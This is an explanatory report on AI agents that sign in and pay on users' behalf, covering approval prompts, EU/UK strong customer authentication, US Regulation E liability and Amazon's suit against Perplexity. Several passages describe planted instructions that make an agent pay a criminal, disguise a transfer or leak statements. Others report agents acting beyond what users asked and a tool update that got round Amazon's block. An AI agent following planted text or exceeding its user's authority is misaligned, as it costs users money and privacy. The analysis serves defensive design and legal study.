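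Attackers already exploit quick approval. In September 2022, Uber reported that someone with a contractor's password had repeatedly tried to sign in. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor, who eventually accepted one. Microsoft said the same year that about 1% of users accept the first simple approval request they receive, even though they haven't tried to sign in. At that rate, an attacker with the passwords of 200 employees would have an 87% chance that at least one of them accepts the first request, if they decide independently.

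Passkeys normally resist this attack because the prompt appears on the device where someone is signing in, or on a phone close to it. W3C calls this physical closeness a key strength, and warns that users "can be tricked into authorizing remotely initiated malicious requests" if an authenticator accepts requests from afar. If an agent's browser runs in a data centre, a developer who wants the user's phone to approve the agent's actions has to relay the requests over the internet. That brings back some of the risk that the contractor at Uber faced, because the user gets a request they didn't start at that moment, from a machine they can't see.

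Meta executives said one reason to ask users less often is that requiring approval for every small action can lead people to approve without thinking, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. A separate system called Sentinel decides whether each action Muse proposes goes ahead, stops or goes to the user. Muse needs approval for more sensitive actions but can proceed with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. Meta also benefits commercially from an agent that interrupts less, but the research supports its reasoning.

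A user is more likely to notice a harmful request when the agent sends fewer prompts. Suppose that one harmful request reaches the user each year. If the agent asks 50 times a day, that request is one among about 18,000. If the agent asks twice a week, it is one among about 100, and the user has a fair chance of noticing something odd.

When users are asked less often, their safety depends more on the software that decides which actions are sensitive. If Sentinel wrongly treats a changed delivery address as routine, the user cannot object. 1Password interrupts users more often. Copes reports that a person has to approve every sign-in 1Password fills for Claude, and that 1Password deliberately offers no mode for running overnight. Requiring approval is reasonable for sign-ins, because they are few and each opens a whole account, but it would be too disruptive for every click that follows.

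### What the prompt has to show

A fingerprint is evidence of intent only if the user could have told from the prompt that something was wrong. "Allow your agent to continue?" fails this test because the user would see the same prompt whether the agent was buying the right ticket or emptying the account.

WebAuthn alone doesn't solve the problem. The client data contains only the type of request, the challenge and the web addresses involved, with no amount or payee, although W3C describes the signature as representing the user's consent to a transaction "such as logging in, or completing a purchase". The airline can record which purchase a challenge belongs to, but that doesn't show what was on the screen, and a user who thought they were signing in may have approved a purchase.

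In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes a way to close this gap. The design replaces the "present" and "verified" flags with one that means the agent is acting within limits its user has signed, and another that means a human approved this particular action. To get that approval, the authenticator sends a summary of the action to the user's own device. The user's passkey then signs a hash of the data describing the action, so nobody can reuse the approval for anything else. The software that runs the agent supplies the website's address from the live connection, because planted text could lead the model to give a false one.

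Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design, and its security analysis is informal. The design would give a service a more accurate message than "user verified", showing that it was dealing with an agent and whether a person had stepped in. It would not prove the person had read the summary. The FIDO Alliance's planned standards are also meant to give users a phishing-resistant way to authorise an agent's actions, according to its chief executive, Shikiar. European payment law already ties some approvals to a specific amount and payee.

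A good prompt should show the action, the recipient, the amount and any other detail a thief would want to change, such as a delivery address. It should also show which agent is asking and whether the action is hard to undo. 1Password's prompt, which according to Copes names the agent, gives enough detail for a sign-in but not for a purchase.

If the agent writes the summary, planted instructions can make it describe a transfer as a seat reservation. So the bank or airline should fill in the details from the order it is about to carry out, and show them in its own app or on another screen that the agent can't alter.

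For large or unusual actions, the service could also ask the user to type the amount, which would make them look at the number. Some disabled users would find typing hard and would need an alternative, such as choosing the right amount from a short list. The prompt should also look different from the one that unlocks the phone, because people touch the fingerprint sensor dozens of times a day without thinking.

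If an agent tries to spend the traveller's 80,000 points, the airline's app might show: "Spend 80,000 points on one seat to Lisbon on 14 January. Passenger: A. Novak. No refunds. Requested by your agent." The traveller could then notice a wrong destination or name before touching the sensor.

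## Strong customer authentication in EU and UK payment law

For many online payments in Europe, the law already requires a prompt that shows the amount and the recipient. Since September 2019, banks and other payment providers in the EU have had to use strong customer authentication (SCA), which checks at least two independent factors. For remote payments, they must also tie the customer's approval to one amount and one recipient, a rule called dynamic linking. The UK adopted these rules as an EU member and kept them after leaving, with thresholds in pounds.

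Strong customer authentication was designed for customers who are awake to respond. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy a flight to Lisbon for up to €200, then goes to bed. At 3 a.m., the agent finds a seat for €180 that may be gone by morning. The traveller hasn't seen the fare, doesn't know which airline is selling it and can't answer a prompt. The payment might go through in one of four ways: the traveller approves it at checkout, an exemption applies, the merchant collects the money under an earlier agreement, or a licensed company starts a bank transfer.

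### What the law requires

The main rule is in PSD2, the EU's second payment services directive, adopted in 2015. Article 4(30) defines SCA as authentication based on at least two of the three standard factors, which it calls knowledge, possession and inherence. A breach of one factor must not make the others less reliable. Article 97 requires SCA when a payer logs in to a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that may carry a risk of fraud.

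Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets out the technical rules for strong customer authentication. Many customers use the same phone to receive their bank's prompt and to scan the fingerprint that answers it, so malware on that phone could compromise both factors. Article 9 requires the payment provider to reduce this risk, for example by using separate secure parts of the phone and checking whether anyone has altered the software.

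The provider must also cut off access to an account after the payer has been inactive for five minutes, compared with the hour that NIST recommends. The shorter timeout does little to limit an agent, which can keep a session open by loading a page every four minutes.

Article 5 sets out dynamic linking. The provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The regulation doesn't prescribe a formula, but a bank might calculate the code like this:

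code = MAC(K, amount ‖ payee ‖ n)

MAC is a keyed hash, like the one in an authenticator app. K is a secret key in the customer's banking app, and n is a number that the bank uses only once. If someone changes €180 to €181 on the way to the bank, the code the bank calculates won't match the one it received, so the bank refuses the payment.

Dynamic linking ties the authentication code only to the amount and the payee. If the agent picks 14 February instead of 14 January and the fare is still €180, the code is valid even though the traveller has the wrong ticket.

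### The traveller approves the payment at checkout

When the agent submits the booking, the airline's site passes the card payment to the traveller's bank, which sends a prompt showing the airline's name and "€180" to the traveller's phone. If the traveller is awake, they can approve it with a fingerprint, and the payment then fully meets the legal requirements. Article 97 is about who authenticates the payment, so it doesn't matter that software filled in the booking form.

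If the traveller is asleep, the prompt expires and the booking fails. Waking the traveller would be legal, but people woken at three in the morning don't read prompts carefully. It is better for the agent to hold the fare, if the airline allows it, and let the traveller approve the payment at breakfast. If the price has risen to €195 by then, the bank needs an approval for €195, even though that is below the traveller's limit.

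### An exemption applies

The technical rules let providers skip SCA for some payments. Providers decide whether to use these exemptions, so neither the customer nor the agent can demand one, and the customer's bank can always require SCA.

| Exemption | Main conditions | The €180 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Low value (Article 16) | At most €30, and since the last SCA either no more than €100 in total or no more than five payments | Too expensive |
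| Recurring (Article 14) | The same amount to the same payee each time, with SCA when the payer sets up the series | A single purchase doesn't qualify |
| Trusted payee (Article 13) | The payer has put the payee on a list held by the bank, using SCA | Possible if the airline is already on the list |
| Low risk (Article 18) | At most €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate, and no warning signs | Possible in the €250 tier |

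The trusted-payee exemption suits an airline that the traveller uses often. However, the law sets no upper limit on such payments, so the exemption would cover a €1,800 fare as well as a €180 one. The agent also can't add a new airline to the list of trusted payees overnight, because that requires SCA.

The low-risk exemption is the most likely to apply to a payment to an unfamiliar airline. It depends partly on the provider's fraud rate, which is the value of its fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. For card payments, the rate may not exceed 0.13% in the €100 tier, 0.06% in the €250 tier and 0.01% in the €500 tier. For bank transfers, the limits are 0.015%, 0.01% and 0.005%. A provider that handled €100 million in remote card payments in a quarter could exempt the €180 fare only if €60,000 or less of that was fraudulent.

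The provider must also find no suspicious signs, such as abnormal spending, unusual software or an odd location. An agent's purchase may show all three, for example when it is made at night, from a browser in a data centre, with an airline the traveller has never used. After a dozen such purchases, the bank may treat them as normal, but it would then be less likely to notice a thief who had taken over the agent.

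An exemption only removes the bank's check. It gives the bank no evidence that the traveller agreed to the purchase.

### The merchant collects under an earlier agreement

PSD2 requires SCA for electronic payments that the payer starts. Merchant-initiated payments, such as a monthly phone bill charged to a saved card, fall outside that rule, but the customer goes through SCA once when setting up the agreement (often called a mandate).

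The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of PSD2, makes this explicit in its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. The April version, in the Council of the European Union's *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2026), limits the exception to payments started "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

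For example, the traveller could sign up with a travel agency that watches fares, authenticate once, and allow it to charge up to €200 when it finds a seat. The agency can then start the payment while the traveller sleeps. This fits the rule, but the software choosing the flight belongs to the agency, which is the merchant.

If the traveller's own agent chooses the flight and clicks "buy", the payment starts on the payer's side. Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, also conclude that agents' payments are not equivalent to merchant-initiated ones. A merchant that labelled the agent's purchase "merchant-initiated" would be avoiding SCA, which the Council's text specifically warns against. The merchant-initiated route is also unavailable if the airline has no earlier agreement with the traveller.

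Under PSD2, a payer has eight weeks to ask for a refund of a merchant-initiated payment if the agreement didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. A traveller who agreed to pay up to €200 would have a strong claim if charged €260 for a fare, but no such claim if charged €180. The new regulation keeps this conditional right for merchant-initiated payments, while direct debits carry an unconditional right to a refund.

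The regulation also extends the idea to bank transfers. A payee will be able to request recurring transfers of varying amounts, and the payer will have to complete SCA only when setting up the arrangement with the bank. According to the Council's text, this becomes possible as soon as the regulation enters into force.

### A licensed service starts a bank transfer

A payment initiation service is a licensed company that starts a transfer from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. The licence lets it send the order, but the bank must still apply SCA with dynamic linking unless the payment is exempt. The sleeping traveller therefore gets a prompt, as with a card payment.

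A question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the EU's technical rules on payments, shows how settled this is. ZNPay, a Czech company, asked whether a bank could require a full login to its app before showing the customer the payment prompt. ZNPay objected to the extra login but took the final approval of the amount and payee for granted. The EBA rejected the question in May 2026 because a 2020 opinion had already dealt with the issue.

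An AI company may need its own licence. Grabowski and Costea argue that an agent which starts payments from a user's account through a payment protocol, without a licensed provider, may be offering payment initiation. They compare this to screen scraping, the older practice in which software logged in to a bank's website as the customer. If they are right, the traveller's permission isn't enough to make such a service legal.

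In the UK, variable recurring payments come closer to what the traveller wants. The customer authenticates once and sets limits, and a licensed service can then make payments within them. But the payee is fixed at the start, so this could work for one chosen travel agency but not for whichever airline turns out to be cheapest.

### Whether an agent can supply a factor

Regulators have said little that directly addresses whether an agent could answer the bank's prompt itself. The EBA's *Payment services and electronic money* page listed no opinion on AI agents in May 2026. Under the EBA's 2019 opinion on the elements of SCA, the number and security code printed on a card are neither a knowledge factor nor a possession factor, so an agent that pays with saved card details has supplied no factors.

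The wording of PSD2 weighs against agents completing these checks themselves. Knowledge is something "only the user" knows, so a password shared with an agent no longer qualifies. The Council's text describes inherence as relating to the body, including "behavioural processes created by the body", such as typing rhythm. An agent's own typing rhythm could not identify the traveller, and if the agent imitated the traveller's, it would be faking a factor.

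The case for a looser reading starts with password managers, which already fill in bank passwords. Few people would say that a password stops being a factor when software types it. PSD2 also allows a licensed payment initiation service to pass a customer's credentials to the bank, as long as it keeps them from everyone else. A user could arguably possess a key through an agent, much as a company possesses goods that its staff hold.

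This shows that software may pass on an authentication factor, but not that it may replace the person who provides it. The licensed service is supervised and passes on credentials for a payment the customer has requested. An agent that holds a password can use it at any time, and instructions planted in text it reads might cause it to use the password for someone else.

The best argument for the agent is that if the key stays in the traveller's phone and the agent only triggers it, the phone is arguably still something only the traveller has, which is the possession factor. But SCA also needs a second factor, normally a PIN or fingerprint, which the traveller has to provide. On this reading, an agent might contribute to one factor but can't complete SCA alone.

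The rules on digital wallets support this distinction between handling a check and answering it. The planned regulation would let a wallet operator verify a customer's factors for the bank, under an outsourcing contract that leaves the bank fully liable. The customer must also complete SCA when adding a card to the wallet. Grabowski and Costea suggest that an agent could work with a separate company that holds the payment credentials and often fits these wallet rules. That would keep the card details from the agent, but the sleeping traveller would still have to answer any SCA prompt.

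The law firm Pinsent Masons expects regulators to need new rules on consent and authorisation for agents' transactions. The firm advises on such rules, but its forecast is consistent with the gap in the regulators' own guidance.

### Whether "up to €200" meets dynamic linking

The traveller could instead complete SCA before going to bed, using a fingerprint and a phone to approve "one flight to Lisbon, up to €200". The agent would then use that approval at 3 a.m. Both factors would be genuine, and the dispute would be about whether the traveller can give approval that far ahead and without knowing the exact flight or price.

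Article 64 of PSD2 allows a payer to consent to a payment, or a series of payments, before the provider carries it out, in a form the two have agreed. So the bank could accept the evening's instruction as authorisation, but dynamic linking would remain a separate requirement.

Supporters of advance approval can argue that it serves the rule's purpose. According to the Council's text, dynamic linking addresses tampering with the payee or the amount between the order and the authentication. A signed ceiling that nobody can alter would also prevent a thief from turning €180 into €1,800. The law already accepts some uncertainty about amounts. A customer who books a hotel or hires a car by card can agree to have an exact sum blocked, and the final bill may be lower.

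The hotel guest, however, knows which hotel is blocking the money. If the traveller had chosen an airline and it could block €200, the same method might work for the flight, although it is meant for bills whose amount nobody can know in advance, and the airline has already set its fare. "Any airline" does not identify a payee, and a code that works for every airline would also work for a fake one.

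An open-ended approval is hard to reconcile with the recitals of the new regulation. According to the Council's text, the codes exist so that users always know how much they are paying and to whom, but at eleven in the evening the traveller knows neither the amount nor the payee. The present rules also require the code to match the amount the payer agreed to, and a spending ceiling doesn't fix that amount.

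An approval for "up to €200, to any airline" therefore fails dynamic linking. A ceiling for one named payee is easier to defend, but a bank that relied on one today would be taking a legal risk. Signed mandates, which record a user's limits in a form others can check, could give the bank better evidence of what the traveller wanted, but they don't change the legal requirements.

### Who bears the loss

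Article 69 of PSD2 requires payers to take all reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe and to report loss or misuse without undue delay. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

Suppose a thief gets the traveller's payment details from the agent and spends €180. The traveller may have to bear up to €50 of that (£35 in the UK), but nothing if they couldn't have noticed the theft before the money was spent. If the traveller was grossly negligent, they may have to bear the whole €180. But under PSD2, if the bank didn't require SCA, even a grossly negligent traveller bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

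Customers are therefore best protected when their bank has asked for the least proof of identity, so banks have a reason to require SCA whenever they suspect that an agent is paying.

Whether giving an agent a bank password is grossly negligent depends on the circumstances. Under the Council's text, gross negligence requires "a significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping credentials beside the card in an open format. Keeping them in an encrypted vault is clearly better. The circumstances listed in the text include whether the user took adequate steps to keep credentials confidential and whether the bank gave clear and specific warnings. A customer who ignored a warning about this particular agent would have a weaker case than one whose bank had buried a general ban in its terms. The bank has to provide the evidence, and it can't use its terms to shift the burden of proof to the consumer.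 Outcomes may also vary by country, because national courts interpret gross negligence differently. The text encourages the EBA to issue guidelines.

The case is harder if no credentials were stolen and the agent itself made the payment. If it bought the wrong date for €180, the traveller probably did authorise the payment, and the dispute is with the airline or the AI company. If it paid €260, the traveller can say they gave permission only up to €200. The bank can reply that it never saw the limit and that the agent used access the traveller had given it.

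An agent that follows planted instructions and pays a criminal €180 for a flight that doesn't exist has stayed within the traveller's limit, even though the traveller didn't want the result. Under PSD2, a record that someone used the card or account doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment, which gives the customer some help. But PSD2 has no rule on whether an agent's mistake counts as the payer's consent, and national laws on acting for another person may differ on this.

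The newer rules on scams may not fill this gap. Under Article 59 of the planned EU regulation, as quoted by The Portugal Brief, a bank must refund a consumer who "was manipulated by a third party pretending to be" that bank. If a scammer uses a fake bank email to manipulate the agent while its user sleeps, it is unclear whether the consumer was manipulated. The UK's reimbursement scheme for customers tricked into making bank transfers raises a similar question. Customers made 126,000 claims under it between October 2024 and June 2025, according to the FCA and PSR, the UK's financial conduct and payment systems regulators. Legislators could settle the issue by stating that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer.

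### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

The new regulation isn't yet law. In May 2026, the European Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs recorded an early agreement with the Council on the text (*Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal*, 2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament's committee approved it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief reports that Parliament's official file lists the final vote for 14 December. The regulation will generally apply 21 months after it enters into force, so the new SCA rules are unlikely to take effect before autumn 2028.

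The new rules won't change much for the sleeping traveller. The Council's text says that SCA should not change substantially, and its recitals on SCA, dynamic linking, merchant-initiated payments and wallets don't mention AI agents. One recital mentions artificial intelligence, but as a tool for banks to detect fraud. The regulation allows two inherence factors, such as a face and a fingerprint, if this doesn't lower security, but both would still have to come from the traveller.

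The regulation leaves the exemptions to new technical standards that the EBA will draft. Those standards are the most practical place to deal with agents. The EBA could, for example, say whether a bank may treat a known agent's purchases as low-risk, and what evidence the bank would need of the limits the customer has set.

According to The Portugal Brief, customers will also be able to set a maximum amount per payment or per period for each payment method. A traveller could keep one card for the agent and cap it at €200. The cap wouldn't authorise the flight payment, but it would limit the damage from a mistake. If the customer raises a limit by phone or app, the new limit takes effect after four hours by default. That delay helps against a scammer on the phone, but a limit raised at bedtime could take effect before the customer wakes.

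Banks will also have to monitor payments for atypical behaviour, and refund customers in full for fraud if they fail to do so. A bank should try to contact the payer before refusing a suspicious payment, but it may decide without making contact if the payment is an instant transfer, which must arrive within ten seconds. Under the Council's text, an unusual payment isn't automatically grounds for suspecting fraud, which should protect some honest night-time purchases. But a bank that can't reach the payer has little evidence beyond the payment itself.

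Grabowski and Costea think existing law only partly addresses the risks of payment agents. They say the EU's AI Act does not currently list payments by agents as a high-risk use, and they want the EU to add them. Listing them would put duties on developers, but a bank would still need to know whether the traveller's evening approval was valid.

### The UK's plans

The UK is considering agents more directly. In March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", as Payment Expert (2026) reported. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes that the FCA had never raised the subject in earlier supervisory messages to payment firms.

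The Treasury followed on 14 July with its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). It wants the UK to lead in agentic payments, which it defines, in words quoted by the law firm Freshfields, as those in which agents "autonomously analyse, initiate, approve, and execute payments". This definition includes approval, which SCA currently reserves for the customer. According to Freshfields, the Treasury acknowledges that the present rules may not fully accommodate agents and asks in particular about authentication standards and liability for unauthorised payments.

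A&O Shearman reports that the government has confirmed it will revoke the SCA requirements in the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the UK's version of PSD2. The FCA will then set the requirements in its own rulebook, which it can change more quickly than Parliament can change a law. Responses to the wider consultation were due by 6 October, according to Linklaters. Until the replacement takes effect, the €180 payment needs SCA in London, as it does in Lisbon, unless an exemption applies.

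The FCA could use this freedom to let customers approve a maximum amount in advance for a named payee, with an expiry date and a limit on the number of payments. For example, a customer could approve one payment of up to €200 to a particular travel agency before Friday, and the bank could enforce those limits without the customer present. But the FCA and the Treasury should decide who pays for an agent's mistakes before they allow such approvals. Otherwise a bank could treat the fingerprint the customer gave in advance as proof that they had agreed to whatever the agent later bought.

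## US banks and Amazon against agents their customers have authorised

In the United States, a customer who gives an agent their bank password may already be responsible for whatever the agent does with the account, and banks usually forbid customers to share their passwords. Amazon also objects to agents that its customers have chosen to use, and it has spent more than a year trying to block one of them from its online store.

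### Agents inside bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 22 October, in *Scoop*, that major US banks were finding third-party agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent permission and their login details. Most banks require humans to log in to their own accounts, so this broke their rules even with the customer's consent. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that many cases involved only a customer giving a username or password to an agent the bank had not vetted.

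In other cases, which sound more alarming, agents contacted call centres or appeared to do things their users had not asked for. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from unnamed people and because a bank can't see what a customer told an agent. For example, an agent that phones the bank to dispute an overdraft fee may seem to be acting without instructions even though its user asked it to call.

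Once an agent has the customer's password, a correct login could come from the customer, an agent following instructions, an agent misled by planted text, or a thief. One executive told Mills it was a struggle to tell whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had "gone rogue".

Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents, according to Mills's sources, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Wells Fargo is also trying to contain the risk. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", which does not rule out agents that log in and follow instructions. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone, and in early November Bank of America warned its customers not to share theirs with agents.

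### Why banks prefer read-only access

Mills reports that most banks already give agents read-only access or are moving towards it. The agent can see the customer's financial information but can't act on it. Banks have long given budgeting apps such as Quicken this kind of access. Typically, the customer signs in on the bank's own page, and the bank issues the app a token that works only for reading balances and transactions. The app never receives the password, and the bank can cancel the token without locking the customer out. The customer also completes the login check, so it still verifies who is signing in.

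Read-only access prevents the most expensive mistakes, such as emptying the account, though an agent may still misread a balance and give bad advice. Instructions planted in text the agent reads could also make it send bank statements to a stranger, revealing the customer's salary, rent and medical bills.

It also can't pay a bill, so some customers will keep sharing their passwords. Several executives told Mills they need a middle ground because customers will want to use agents. One option is for the agent to prepare a payment and the customer to approve it in the bank's own app.

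### Who pays for a $900 mistake

Regulation E is the main US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Under its definition in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the "access device", the person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to start transfers. A bank username and password fit that description.

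Suppose a customer gives an agent the bank password and asks it to pay a $90 electricity bill. The agent picks a payee with a similar name and sends $900, and nobody can get the money back. If a friend had done this, the rule on liability would be clear. Under the official staff comment reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or other helper exceeds the authority given, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

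| How the $900 left the account | What the customer is likely to lose |
|---|---|
| A friend who has the password sends it to the wrong payee | $900 |
| An agent that has the password does the same | Probably $900 |
| The agent does it after the customer has told the bank that its transfers are no longer authorised | Probably nothing |
| A thief steals the password and takes the money, and the customer reports the theft within two business days of learning of it | At most $50 |
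| The customer learns of the theft but tells nobody, and the thief takes the money a week later | At most $500 |
| Planted instructions make the agent pay a criminal | Unclear |

The $50 and $500 limits come from eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. The $500 limit applies only if the bank can show that a prompt report would have prevented the loss. Customers also have to check their statements, because if they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, the limits don't cover later transfers that the bank could have stopped had they reported it in time.

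Deleting the password from the agent's settings doesn't count as notifying the bank. A customer who no longer trusts an agent should notify the bank and also change the password, since the bank may not recognise the agent if it logs in again.

### Whether an agent is a "person"

Regulation E, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and software is neither. This seems to help the customer, because the exception applies only if the customer gave the access device to a person.

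However, the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer made it. If the agent is just a tool, either the customer or the company that runs the agent made the transfer. If the customer made it, it isn't unauthorised, and the customer loses the $900. If the company made it, the company counts as a person because it is an organisation, but the exception applies if the customer gave it the password, so the customer still loses the money.

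Mondaq's legal alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* reaches the same result and calls it "largely settled" for helpers that are "human or AI". Backbase's *AI in banking* calls it an open question whether an agent counts as an authorised delegate. Backbase sells software to banks and isn't a legal authority, but it is right that Regulation E doesn't mention AI agents. Whether an agent counts as an authorised delegate makes little difference for an ordinary mistake.

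It matters more if a criminal plants instructions that make the agent send the $900. The customer can argue that the criminal started the transfer and was never given anything by the customer. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* support part of this argument, since they treat a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing access details and then uses them. The bank can reply that this criminal never had the password and that the payment came from an agent the customer had given access to the account. The customer's argument seems fairer, because the criminal manipulated the agent rather than the customer, but a court or the CFPB would have to settle it.

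Customers are much better protected if the access they grant is read-only. A token that can't start a transfer isn't an access device under the CFPB's definition, so sharing only that token doesn't trigger the exception. If $900 then disappears, the bank can't argue that the customer gave away the means of taking it.

A bank's ban on password sharing affects liability less than customers might expect. According to the CFPB, a consumer's negligence can't raise the limits on their liability for unauthorised transfers, and the account agreement can't waive those limits. EU law, by contrast, can make a grossly negligent customer bear the whole loss.

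Banks have reason to worry about agents even though Regulation E often puts the loss on the customer. If a customer denies making a transfer, the law requires the bank to show that it was authorised, which may be hard if the bank can't tell an agent from a thief.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the user is signed in. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon alleges that on 19 August 2025 it put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access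 to marketplace*).

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the CFAA requires Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, that it obtained information, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

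On 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts during the case. The judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had refused access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court overturned the order on 4 August.

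### What the appeals court decided about permission

An older case supported the district court's approach. Power Ventures ran a service that sent messages through Facebook accounts with the account holders' consent, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had refused. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw that person out even if the friend agreed to the visit.

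At the Perplexity hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested a similar comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity walks in. Tung said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

The August ruling rejected that view because of how Comet works. When a user asks for a kettle, the assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. The user's browser carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the user was the one who accessed Amazon.

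The court didn't decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a service's refusal, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon at all. Companies whose own computers connect to the service could still be liable under Power Ventures. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on remote machines, so courts might treat an order placed through it differently from the same order placed through Comet, although Amazon would receive the same login in both cases.

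The judges also worried that ordinary shoppers could face criminal charges if using an agent against a website's wishes counted as hacking. But they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users, since the court has identified them as the ones who access the site. A shopper who breaks Amazon's terms could lose their account or, in theory, face a claim for breach of contract.

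The same reasoning could hurt bank customers if a court applied it to Regulation E, because an agent's mistaken $900 transfer would then count as the customer's own. But the Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to computer-access law, so no court has to extend it that way.

### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

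Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended heavily on how Comet works, so the accusation could matter a lot if Amazon proves it. The case is now back in the district court, which has not yet decided who wins.

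A company can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn pages was probably not hacking, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. That case also involved fake profiles, and hiQ itself had accepted LinkedIn's agreement. Amazon's terms most clearly bind its customers, so Amazon may have to show that Perplexity also agreed to them or wrongly led customers to break them.

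### Whose permission should count

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. If a customer can ask a friend to buy a kettle for them, Perplexity sees no reason to treat software differently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

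Perplexity also argues that Amazon is protecting its own business. *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (Sriram and Nair, 2025) reports that Amazon has a shopping assistant called Rufus and a tool called Buy For Me, which lets customers buy from other brands inside Amazon's app. Amazon also sells advertising, which has little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product. Perplexity gains from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. If every large shop admitted only its own agent, customers would have no independent agent to compare prices across shops.

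Amazon replies that businesses which buy from others on a customer's behalf should be open about it and accept a refusal. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. On 20 September, it began blocking Meta's agent Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, scrapes account data and bypasses personalised recommendations. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods".

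The first three complaints concern account security, and Amazon has good reason to care about them. Its accounts hold saved cards and home addresses, and it can't watch for misbehaving agents if they all look like customers. The fourth is mostly about how Amazon sells things. A customer who sends an agent to find a particular kettle has chosen to skip the recommendations, just as a shopper with a list may ignore a shop's displays.

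The appeals court found Amazon's security evidence unpersuasive, and it considered the claim that the assistant might pick a worse product or price to be weak and abstract. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The court was judging the evidence in one case, and a bank might be able to show more serious risks.

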